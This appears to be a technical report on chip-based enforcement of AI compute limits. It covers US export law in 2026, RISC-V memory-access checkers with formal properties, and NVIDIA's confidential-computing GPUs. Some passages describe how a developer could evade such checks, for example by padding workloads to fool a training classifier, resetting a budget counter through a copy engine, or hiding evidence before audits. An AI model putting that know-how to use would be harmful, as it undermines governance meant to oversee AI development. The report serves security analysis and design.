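Training changes a model's weights, while inference (running a finished model) only reads them. Making the weights read-only would not prevent training, though, because inference also needs writable memory for intermediate results. A program could copy the weights there and train the copy using only permitted reads and writes. Limiting the writable memory would make this less convenient, but an owner with enough chips could spread the job across them.

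The arithmetic doesn't identify the type of job either. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a large job may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, whatever the job is. A developer with a private data centre could claim that 80% of its compute goes to inference when all of it is working on one training run.

Other measurements can help identify large training runs, which tend to use many chips at a steady, high rate and with recognizable patterns of communication. A classifier could look for these signs, but a developer could add irrelevant work to hide them or keep adjusting the workload until the classifier accepted it.

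Reading the program in advance is more fundamentally limited by Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A log of the operations that ran avoids this problem, and Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising research direction. They would have the guarantee processor check the log by recomputing a random sample. They estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 KB of log per second, or 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis.

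Such a log might well show that training took place, but not its purpose. Two laboratories could train the same model on the same virology papers, one to design vaccines and the other to design a weapon, and the chips would perform identical operations. Verifying an agreement about purpose requires people who can ask questions and inspect what happens outside the chip.

### Law and policy in late 2026

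As of early December 2026, no US law seems to require AI chips to enforce any of these limits, but Congress is close to acting on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips are tracked, either by location or through inventory checks. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, though the final text had not yet appeared. Two other bills would go with it, one banning sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting chipmaking equipment.

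Even the Chip Security Act may not lead to changes in any chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement and could choose audits alone. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

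The US government already uses a compute threshold, but enforces it through export licences. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to have a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027.

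Public money for chip-based limits has mainly funded research. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop a prototype that industry could take over. It argues that chipmakers and AI developers are unlikely to build the technology in time on their own.

On 30 November, NVIDIA said that cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out GPUs must use its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess where they are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date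 and that outside researchers put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a GPU in Malaysia from one in China, but not to identify the building it is in.

### The case against enforcement in the chip

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. NVIDIA did not confirm this. Location tracking is also much easier than most of the other limits, so its feasibility is only weak evidence that they are feasible.

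The association and other opponents also fear that the bill would reduce the industry's exports, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. Three companies that develop location technology told Congress that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Both predictions could be right, since a buyer who cannot get an export licence today may accept a tracked chip, while a buyer with a choice of suppliers may not.

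Backdoors are a more serious worry for an international agreement, because anyone who gained control of a mechanism that can stop chips could use it as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification and have the device lock if the outputs differ. This would make a secret backdoor in one processor much less useful, but a faulty or malicious processor could stop the accelerator by disagreeing with the other.

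Formal proofs could address part of this worry. Aarne and Petrie expect them to suit firmware and the guarantee processor's logic, though not physical defences. But a proof cannot prevent abuse by whoever legitimately controls the rules. If a government holds the licensing keys, even a perfectly verified chip will stop when that government withholds a licence, whether over a treaty violation or a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance.

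Requiring several parties to approve each change would reduce the risk of abuse. Petrie and Aarne also consider guaranteeing every owner a minimum level of performance that no later update could take away. If that level is too high, the mechanism loses much of its power to enforce rules, and if it is too low, the guarantee is nearly worthless. If somebody found a security flaw in the guaranteed version, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

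## Writing the access rules for an accelerator

Suppose firmware has configured PMP on every core of a chip so that customers' programs cannot write to a budget counter. A program can still reset the counter if it can give commands to a copy engine:

1. The program writes the total it wants, say zero, to a buffer of its own.
2. It writes a command to the copy engine's control registers to copy 12 bytes from that buffer to the counter's address.
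3. The copy engine carries out the command, and the counter is back at zero.

PMP does not prevent this, because the copy engine's accesses bypass the core. RISC-V International gives this gap as the reason for developing IOPMP.

Routing every copy command through firmware would be too slow, so hardware has to check accesses on their way to memory. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins et al., 2026) divides this job into identifying who issued an access and comparing that identity with the rules. The paper describes the comparison as fairly straightforward. Chipmakers have never standardized identification, however, and the number of parties the hardware can distinguish ranges from 2 to 80 among the commercial chips the paper lists.

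The check can sit in front of the memory or at the output of each requester. A check at the memory covers every requester, but each access must carry an identifier showing which requester issued it. A check at a requester's output needs no identifiers because only one requester connects to it, and it can block many forbidden requests before they congest the interconnect, the shared wiring between requesters and memory. But the chip then needs a check for every requester, and if the designer forgets one, that requester can access the memory unchecked.

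### IOPMP, Worlds and supervisor domains

IOPMP applies PMP-style rules to requesters other than harts. Every access carries a requester-role identifier (RRID), a number that stands for a device or for one channel of a device. The rules come in groups called memory domains. When an access arrives, the circuit does the following:

1. It looks up which memory domains belong to the RRID.
2. It compares the access with the rules in those domains. Each rule has an address range and permissions, encoded much as in a PMP entry.
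3. If a priority rule matches, the lowest-numbered one decides, as in PMP. Among the rules without priority, one permissive match is enough.
4. If no rule matches, the access fails.

*Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can switch an RRID to different groups of rules with a single write. Software can also lock rules so that an attacker who takes over the firmware cannot change them. However, IOPMP doesn't define how accesses get their RRIDs, so a chip could fully comply with the IOPMP specification and still let one device use another's RRID.

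RISC-V Worlds defines a world identifier (WID) that every access carries, whether it comes from an application, an operating system or a device. Firmware or a root of trust normally assigns the worlds at start-up and does not change them until the next reset. A world checker in front of the memory holds a list of address ranges, each with a read bit and a write bit for every world. With 32 worlds, each range needs 64 bits. A later proposal allows 128 worlds, which would take 256 bits per range.

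A supervisor domain is an operating system or hypervisor, with everything it runs, that the hardware isolates from others on the same chip. A machine-mode program called the root domain security manager gives each domain a memory protection table, which lists the domain's permissions for each 4 KiB page of physical memory. The tables are in ordinary memory, so they can be much larger than a set of registers. A hart works for one domain at a time and needs only that domain's table. Devices may keep running while their domain is idle, so the check on device accesses needs every domain's table at all times and must use the device's identity to select the right one. Cunha and colleagues warn that a single fault in the security manager could undermine isolation across the whole system.

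Many servers also have an IOMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use, much as page tables do for programs. The operating system or hypervisor usually controls it, so it offers little protection against that software.

### Speed and size

Cunha and colleagues built an IOPMP and a world checker and used each to control a DMA engine on an open-source RISC-V chip design. They measured the extra delay when the engine transferred one word at a time. They left out the device check for supervisor domains because looking up a table in memory takes an unpredictable amount of time, which is a poor fit for the real-time systems they had in mind.

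| Design | Smallest unit it can isolate | Number of domains | Added delay per access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | An application | 32, or 128 in the later proposal | 2 clock cycles |
| Supervisor domains | An operating system | 64 | Not measured |
| IOPMP | A hardware requester | Up to 65,535 RRIDs, which do not stand for software | 3 cycles at best, 10 if the match is in the eighth memory domain |

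The IOPMP's delay varies because the circuit examines one memory domain per cycle. The world checker compares an access with all its ranges at once. (Sahita and colleagues describe the number of supervisor domains as unlimited, so the figure of 64 may depend on the draft.)

With only two rules, the world checker needed about half as much circuitry as the IOPMP, though the gap closed as the number of rules grew. Adding identifiers enlarged the IOPMP the most, since it needs at least eight more bytes of registers for each one. A checker with 16 rules added about 15% to the area of a small chip with a single hart. The researchers also tried a world checker in which each range lists only the worlds that may use it, and they estimate this could reduce the chip's area by up to about 5% when there are many worlds.

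The comparison probably makes IOPMP look somewhat worse than it has to, since the researchers say deeper pipelining would improve their version. The figures also matter less for a large accelerator, where the checker would take up a much smaller share of the chip and long transfers would hide a delay of a few cycles. An accelerator's designers would care more about how many accesses the checker can handle at once, which the researchers did not measure.

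### Is IOPMP an official standard?

Sources disagree about whether IOPMP has been ratified. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), a conference talk abstract, lists it among the RISC-V extensions that NVIDIA created for its own chips and that were "later ratified". Meeting notes from OpenHW, an open-source hardware group, predicted ratification by the end of 2025.

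Official records show that both were wrong, or at least early. The minutes of RISC-V International's technical steering committee, *2025-12-10 TSC Overflow Meeting* (2025), show that the IOPMP specification was still awaiting feedback in December 2025 and needed a new timeline. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* shows that the committee voted 22 to 1 in the summer of 2026 to give the IOPMP group another year. By 24 August, the list included a vote to send SPMP to the board for ratification, but no such vote for IOPMP.

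RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* also lacked IOPMP in late August. That is weak evidence on its own, because the library didn't list the newly ratified SPMP either, but taken together the records leave little doubt that IOPMP was still a draft then. Zabrocki may have been thinking of pointer masking, the extension he names just before IOPMP.

Worlds and supervisor domains were not ratified either. Worlds went through an internal review in January and February 2026, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, and the supervisor-domain group received a one-year extension along with the IOPMP group.

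Chipmakers can use a specification before it is ratified, as NVIDIA has with IOPMP. Ratification matters for a proof because RISC-V International never revises a ratified specification, and any change has to come as a separate extension. A proof against a draft may need to be redone when the draft changes, and a certificate would have to name the exact version.

### A table for four requesters

The example here is a small accelerator with a guarantee processor on the same chip. Four requesters can access its memory: the compute engines, which do the arithmetic; a copy engine; the host port, which carries the host computer's accesses; and the guarantee processor.

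The memory has four non-overlapping regions. The first holds the policy code, which is the program that the guarantee processor runs. The second holds the budget counter from the compute-licence example. The third, workload memory, holds the customer's program, the model's weights, and intermediate results. The fourth, the staging buffer, holds data on its way between the host and workload memory.

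| Requester | Policy code | Budget counter | Workload memory | Staging buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute engines | – | – | Read, write | – |
| Copy engine | – | – | Read, write | Read, write |
| Host port | – | Read | – | Read, write |
| Guarantee processor | Read | Read, write | Read | Read, write |

Fetching an instruction counts as a read, and any access outside the four regions fails. The host can read the counter so the chip's owner can see how much of the budget is left. No requester, not even the guarantee processor, can write the policy code, so a bug in that code cannot cause the processor to overwrite it. A start-up circuit loads a signed copy of the code at each reset, before the four requesters start.

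The table stops the host from using the copy engine to reach the counter or the policy code, because the engine has no access to either. It does not protect workload memory in the same way. The host port has no direct access to that memory, but if the host can give the engine commands, it can have any part of it copied to the staging buffer and read it there. The owner needs this route to load work and collect results. The table therefore cannot keep a model's weights from the owner, which is not its aim.

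One remedy is to give the copy engine two identifiers, one for transfers the host requests and one for all others, each with its own row in the table. IOPMP allows this because an RRID can identify a single channel of a device.

### Four properties

To state the properties, let *i* be the identifier that an access carries, *t* its type (read or write), *x* the address of its first byte and *s* its size in bytes. Region *R* runs from lo(*R*) up to but not including hi(*R*). *T*(*i*, *R*, *t*) is true if the table grants requester *i* access of type *t* to region *R*. The symbol ↔ means "exactly when" and ∃ means "there is".

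1. Correct decisions: granted(*i*, *t*, *x*, *s*) ↔ ∃*R*: lo(*R*) ≤ *x* ∧ *x* + *s* ≤ hi(*R*) ∧ *T*(*i*, *R*, *t*)
2. Complete mediation: if access *m* arrives at the memory in clock cycle *n*, then ∃*k* ≤ *n*: the checker received *m* in cycle *k* and granted it
3. Control of the table: *T*′ ≠ *T* ∧ ¬reset → tablewrite ∧ *i* = guarantee processor
4. Genuine identities: id(*m*) = ID(unit(*m*))

In the third formula, *T*′ is the table one clock cycle later, and "tablewrite" means that the circuit is carrying out a table write with identifier *i*. In the fourth, id(*m*) is the identifier that access *m* carries, unit(*m*) is the requester that actually issued it, and ID gives each requester's proper identifier. No two of the four requesters may share an identifier.

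Together, the four properties protect the budget counter. Suppose a write reaches the counter. Complete mediation means the checker granted it, and correct decisions mean the table allowed it for the identifier it carried. Only the guarantee processor can change the table, so as long as it never gives any other identifier write access to the counter, the write must have carried the guarantee processor's own identifier. Because identities are genuine, the guarantee processor issued the write. If any of the four properties fails, this argument fails, and there may be a way to reset the counter.

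### Correct decisions

This property resembles the PMPChecker proof. The result would hold for every possible table, so nobody would have to repeat the proof when the permissions changed.

The design determines how closely the proof follows the Berkeley one. The world checker that Cunha and colleagues built is combinational, so the same approach should work almost unchanged. Their IOPMP may need several cycles for a decision, and a proof would have to show that the decision is correct whichever memory domain contains the match. With memory protection tables, the decision also depends on data in memory and any cached copies, so the model would have to include both.

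The formula requires the whole access to fit inside one region. This matters more on an accelerator than on a processor, because a copy engine can move hundreds of bytes in one access. If the staging buffer ended just below the counter, a 256-byte write starting 128 bytes before the end of the buffer would run into the counter. A checker that looked only at the first byte would allow it. The sum *x* + *s* must also be computed with one more bit than an address has. Otherwise, a very large size could make the sum overflow to a small value, as happened in OpenSBI.

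### Complete mediation

For this property, the model has to include the interconnect, its queues and every port into the memory as well as the checker, because a path around the checker does not appear in the checker's own RTL. Debug ports need particular attention, since engineers use them to read the memory of a faulty chip. The start-up circuit also writes to memory but is not in the table, so the proof must show that it stops before the other requesters start.

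An access may wait in a queue after the check, so the proof has to follow it over time. Here *m* stands for the complete access, including its address and data. If a queue attached one access's data to another's address, the memory would receive an access that the checker never approved, and the proof would fail.

The formula still allows a queue to deliver the same approved write twice. A repeated write to the counter could restore an earlier, lower total and give the owner back some of the budget. A stricter version would require a separate check for each write that arrives.

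### Control of the table

The model for this property must include the table's registers and all the logic that can change them. The property compares two moments one clock cycle apart, like the lock-bit formula that would have caught Rocket Chip's fault, so one-step induction may well be enough. A separate formula should require each reset to restore a safe starting table.

In IOPMP and Worlds, software changes the rules by writing to memory-mapped registers, so access to those registers must also be restricted. If entries in the table controlled this access, one bad entry could let the host port rewrite all the others. It is safer to build the restriction into the circuit, which would then ignore any write to the table that does not carry the guarantee processor's identifier. Leaving such registers open to less trusted software caused the flaw in the ThunderX-1.

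The formula doesn't prevent the guarantee processor from making bad changes. A bug in the policy code could give the host port write access to the counter, and all four properties would still hold. Locking the counter's rules until the next reset would remove that risk, and the proof could then cover the lock too. Accesses may also be under way while the table changes, so the draft IOPMP chapter *Programming IOPMPs* requires the circuit to check each against either the complete old settings or the complete new ones.

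### Genuine identities

The circuit carries id(*m*) with each access, but an ordinary circuit has no independent record of unit(*m*), the requester that issued it. Verifiers can add this record to the model as a second label, which is attached when the requester issues the access and which nothing in the modelled circuit can alter. The proof must then show that the two labels agree whenever an access reaches the checker. This requires modelling every requester's output and the interconnect between the requesters and the checker.

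The proof is simplest if the designer wires a different fixed number into each requester's port, but fixed numbers can be too coarse. On NXP's S32G processors, all the cores in a cluster share one identifier, so no table can give them different permissions. The compute engines in the small accelerator also share one, so the table can't separate two customers whose programs run on different engines.

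If software assigns the identifiers, the model has to include that software. Lin (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 00/12] Add RISC-V Worlds ISA support to OpenSBI* proposes firmware code for chips with Worlds. A root of trust can set the WID for machine mode, and OpenSBI then locks it. When a hart wakes from sleep, OpenSBI locks the WID again but does not check that the root of trust has restored the right value. A wrong value would leave the hart locked to another world's identity, and the world checker would apply that world's permissions. Lin lists this as a known limitation, and a proof that covered only normal start-up would miss it.

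### What NVDLA leaves to the rest of the chip

The permission table omits the control registers that software uses to command the copy engine and the compute engines. NVIDIA's NVDLA design shows why the table should include them.

The command module that Hasan and colleagues tested has no privilege check. Each request has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for an address and two for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender, so no circuit inside the module could tell a trusted sender from an untrusted one. The designers also fixed the module's "ready" signal at 1, so it accepts every request. All but one of the test requests that got through were writes, and some went to units that handle DMA.

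The tests did not show an attack on memory, but the researchers note that control over these units could expose or redirect a model's weights and results. An attacker might, for instance, point NVDLA's own DMA at a chosen address. The access would then come from NVDLA with the right identifier and permissions, so all four properties could hold even while the attacker decided what NVDLA read and wrote.

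If only a trusted controller is connected to the command port, the missing check does no harm. A proof about the module alone would therefore have to take the form of an implication:

every request at the port comes from a trusted sender → only trusted senders change NVDLA's settings

This is very easy to prove, because the assumption already contains nearly everything that has to be shown, but nobody may then prove the assumption. NVDLA's designers might expect a filter elsewhere on the chip, while the company that builds the chip expects NVDLA to check requests itself. Both could have correct proofs about their own parts, and the finished chip would still let anyone command the accelerator. To prevent this, the block's designers should state the assumption as a formula, and the chip's designers should have to prove that the interconnect satisfies it.

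Hasan and colleagues suggest three changes, which affect the proof in different ways:

- A filter in the interconnect, in front of the module, leaves NVDLA as it is. The chip's designers then have to prove that the filter works and that no request can avoid it.
- Adding the sender's identity or privilege level to each request would make a check inside the module possible. The chip's designers would still have to prove that this information is genuine.
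- The module could raise its "ready" signal only for authorized requests. This would not work on its own, because the present 50 bits contain nothing on which to base the decision.

Combining the last two would let NVDLA's designers prove the check once for every chip that uses the block, so each chip's designers would have less to prove. But it would change the format of the requests, so existing chip designs would have to change too.

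For the small accelerator, the list of integration assumptions would include at least these:

- The memory has no port other than the checker's output.
- Each requester's identifier comes from fixed wiring at its own port.
- Only the intended requesters can write to the engines' control registers.
- The start-up circuit finishes before the other requesters begin.
- The debug port is off.

An engineer with the RTL for the whole chip could try to prove the first four. The last often depends on a setting that the manufacturer applies after the chip leaves the production line, and no proof about the RTL can show that the manufacturer applied it.

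## How NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs isolate memory, and what their firmware controls

In 2023 NVIDIA introduced a mode for its H100 GPU, called confidential computing, that hides a customer's work from the company operating the server. The customer's operating system runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the host processor encrypts that machine's memory so that even the hypervisor cannot read it. The GPU's mode extends this protection to the data on the card.

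NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but no detailed specification of how its data-centre GPUs isolate memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the design by recording what NVIDIA's drivers send to an H100 and comparing it with the patents. Their findings are enough to write part of an access table like the one for the four-requester accelerator.

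The mode is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and PCIe link, and who may try to install other firmware on the GPU. It doesn't cover attackers who shut the service down or open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode protects the customer from the server's operator, but a compute limit must also hold against the customer. The customer's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and has every privilege needed to configure the GPU, so the mode would not enforce a compute limit as it stands. It does use the kinds of hardware and firmware that such a limit would need.

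### The protected region

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside part of its memory as the compute protected region. The main rules are these:

| Requester | Protected region | Memory outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute engines | Read, write | No access once they have used the protected region |
| Copy engines | Read, write | Read, write; data leaving the protected region is encrypted |
| Host, over PCIe | – | Read, write |

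To load a model, the driver encrypts it inside the confidential virtual machine and puts the encrypted copy in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can access. A copy engine fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results follow the same path in reverse.

Two of these rules are more complicated than anything in PMP. Whether a compute engine may use outside memory depends on what it did earlier, so the check has to keep some state. If used(*e*) means that engine *e* has accessed the protected region, the rule is:

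used(*e*) ∧ outside(*x*) → ¬granted(*e*, *x*)

A proof would also have to show that nothing clears used(*e*) while the engine still holds protected data.

When data leaves the protected region, the copy engine must do more than allow or deny the access. It must write an encrypted version of exactly what it read, so the proof has to cover the encryption circuit and its counters as well as the address check. All the command channels on one copy engine share the same keys, but each channel keeps its own counters, which advance with every message so that an attacker cannot successfully replay an old one. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM encryption, and encrypting two messages with the same key and counter value can expose their contents. The proof therefore needs an invariant that no two channels sharing a key ever use the same counter value. NVIDIA presumably ensures this by giving each channel a separate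 range.

Data inside the protected region is not encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that this keeps computation fast. On a B300, a newer NVIDIA GPU, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode, while transfers from the host to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 GB per second for a single program session. Without encryption, access control is the only protection for data inside the GPU package, so a forbidden read that got through would return readable data. A PMP-style proof would rule out this kind of failure, so it would be more valuable here than on a chip that also encrypts its memory.

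### The registers that stay visible

The host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing registers in a 16 MB window of addresses. A register left open could undo the other protections, as happened on the ThunderX-1, so in confidential mode a filter called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the window from the host.

The researchers behind *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested the filter by reading the entire window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on:

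| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The filter clearly hides most values, cutting the number visible from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. Some exceptions are expected because the host needs certain registers to manage the GPU. But NVIDIA hasn't published what the 1,042 locations do, and the researchers ask it to explain them. The list is short enough that someone with the manual could check every entry.

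The scan only read registers, and a register that returns zero might still accept a write. A zero could also mean that the filter is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. The scan also covered only one state of the GPU, and a register might become accessible during a reset or after an error. A proof of complete mediation would cover every state and every write, but it would need the RTL for the filter and everything behind it.

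### Three controllers and 44 keys

Three small RISC-V processors inside the GPU run the firmware that sets up and operates this mode:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and carries out the driver's commands.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and erases freed memory.

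The driver and the GSP establish a shared secret when the mode starts, and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 protect transfers through the eight copy engines, six protect communication with the GSP, and six protect communication with SEC2. The GSP firmware that negotiates the secret is therefore part of the trusted computing base of every data path.

The division of work among the controllers is partly unclear. An NVIDIA talk attributed the set-up of confidential mode and the attestation reports to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents attribute them to SEC2. The researchers found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes both generations as starting up without SEC2. The researchers point out that which controller does these jobs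 doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. It does matter for a formal proof, because the model has to include whichever controller sets the rules.

### What the host can still observe

The researchers identified six kinds of traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. They reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

| Traffic | What is protected | What is exposed or unknown |
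|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Message headers and queue positions, which the host can also alter |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Time taken, which gives a hint of the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents of the reports | When a new report arrives |
| Moving memory between processor and GPU | Nearly all commands and signals | The queue that sets up the process, although SEC2 checks the commands' signatures |
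| Erasing freed memory | Integrity of the commands | The commands themselves, and an unprotected signal that the job is done |
| Programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed-source |

None of this gives the host a model's weights. The most serious consequence is probably that a host could reorder, repeat or omit commands to the GSP, which the researchers describe as a partial loss of integrity.

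Checking a memory rule alone would not reveal these weaknesses, because the host is allowed to access the staging buffer. Ruling them out would also require proving, for instance, that the GSP carries out each command exactly once and in the order the driver sent it, and that no memory passes to a new user until SEC2 has overwritten it. The driver cannot confirm the overwrite from a completion signal that the host can alter. The risk is smaller between customers, since SEC2 can also reset the GPU and wipe its memory before the host can see it.

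### How the firmware starts

Much of the GSP's firmware isn't stored on the GPU. NVIDIA ships it with its drivers, so an ordinary driver update can replace it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives the start-up sequence on the H100:

1. The FSP starts from code in read-only memory, which checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The driver puts two GSP programs in ordinary host memory and tells the FSP where the first one is.
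3. The FSP copies that program into the GPU, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
4. This small program copies in the much larger resource manager, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

If the FSP checked the program in host memory and then copied it, the host could replace the program between the two steps. A specification for the boot code should therefore require the GSP to execute exactly the bytes the FSP checked.

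According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver's message to the FSP includes the signature, a hash of the program (a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes) and the public key for checking the signature. Because the message supplies the key, the specification must also require the key to be NVIDIA's. Otherwise an attacker could sign hostile firmware with their own key and supply both.

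The GPU's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its signed firmware. The documentation calls these settings knobs, and software can change them through the FSP without a firmware update. They include confidential mode, the configuration of the links between GPUs, and the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines. Each has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A proof about the firmware would have to hold for every combination of these settings, or a certificate would have to list the permitted combinations.

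### What attestation establishes

Before sending any data to the GPU, the customer's software can request an attestation report from it. NVIDIA gives each GPU a permanent secret key during manufacturing. The GPU derives another key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs the report with the derived key. The report has room for 64 measurements, which are hashes of firmware and configuration.

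A verifier checks that the signature chains back to NVIDIA's root certificate and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any certificate in that chain. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of expected hashes for that firmware version and compares them with the hashes in the report. If everything matches, the customer can allow programs to run on the GPU.

Matching hashes show that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is correct. Suppose a programming mistake in the GSP firmware makes the protected region end 4 KiB too early. If NVIDIA signs that release and publishes its hashes, every GPU running it would pass attestation, even though the host could read the last 4 KiB of each customer's data.

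TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that a 2026 update fixed 14 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's drivers and related software, including products for data centres. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes a driver flaw from the same year that could give a user improper access to GPU resources. Both cases concern drivers on the host processor, not firmware on the GPU, but in confidential mode the driver is also part of the trusted computing base.

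The verifier looks up the hashes for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw can still match the hashes for that version. The customer has to set a minimum version or rely on NVIDIA to revoke the old one.

Attestation can also leave out parts of the system. A customer of a B300 server may rent two, four or eight GPUs that communicate through shared switches, which the host controls. Yin and Wang found that the customer cannot yet verify the program that manages the switches, its configuration or the routes it has set. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the traffic between the GPUs as encrypted, so a wrong route should not expose readable data. But no signed evidence would support a claim about which GPUs are connected, and a cap on the number of linked chips depends on such a claim.

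### NVIDIA's own RISC-V cores

The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are only a few of the RISC-V cores on an NVIDIA chip. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a report on a talk by an NVIDIA vice president, puts the number at 10 to 40 per chip. The cores control functions such as power, video and memory, and more than 30 applications share the same basic software. The GSP is the most powerful, with "full access to everything in the GPU".

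The shared software includes a separation kernel, a small program that divides a core's work into partitions and keeps them apart. On the GSP, each virtual machine that shares the GPU has its own partition. According to RISC-V International, engineers can verify the partitions separately. They could also reuse a proof about the kernel in many of the 30 applications.

The Berkeley method should carry over most directly to these cores. Zabrocki's abstract about them mentions IOPMP but not ordinary PMP, though a RISC-V separation kernel would normally need either PMP or page tables to isolate its partitions.

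Public descriptions of the hardware are too vague to formalize. The Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers NVIDIA's older controllers and their RISC-V successors, has one sentence about the IOPMP block, which states that it controls the DMA engine's access to external memory. The accompanying diagram, which the documentation calls inexact, instead puts the block in front of the controller's internal memory. An outsider cannot tell which of these two different rules to formalize.

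### What NVIDIA has proved with SPARK

NVIDIA writes some of its most sensitive firmware in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language with tools that prove properties of programs. Most public information about this work comes from AdaCore, which sells those tools and so has an interest in reporting success, though it quotes NVIDIA's engineers by name.

AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes a trial at NVIDIA in late 2018, in which a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK in three months. One program was a root of trust for several other security processors, and the other resized protected memory regions. By mid-2022, NVIDIA had trained more than 50 developers in SPARK. They had used it in parts of the GPU firmware, in start-up code, and in components of an "isolation kernel",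 which may well be the separation kernel.

The main result is a proof that selected modules have no run-time errors for any input. They never read past the end of an array, for example, or compute a number too large for its type. Such errors are among the most common causes of security flaws, and an NVIDIA manager estimates that SPARK rules out about 70% of the common flaws.

But code without run-time errors can still do the wrong thing. The imaginary GSP firmware that ended the protected region 4 KiB too early would pass a check for run-time errors, because the address it sets is wrong but valid. Catching this bug requires a functional specification, such as a contract stating that every page of the customer's data lies inside the region.

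SPARK can check such contracts, and NVIDIA has apparently written some. AdaCore says NVIDIA proves that its root-of-trust applications meet their specifications, and quotes an engineer who needed proof that critical parts of an embedded operating system match a model. NVIDIA does not seem to have published these specifications, the proofs or the code, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerns memory isolation on the H100. According to Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA*, NVIDIA and AdaCore have published a process for developing software with SPARK, based on NVIDIA's operating system for self-driving cars. This process could help another company produce its own proofs, but it is not evidence about a GPU.

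The proofs also don't cover code in other languages that the SPARK code calls. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), an NVIDIA engineer explains that SPARK proves that the conditions for such a call hold, but engineers have to test what the called code does.

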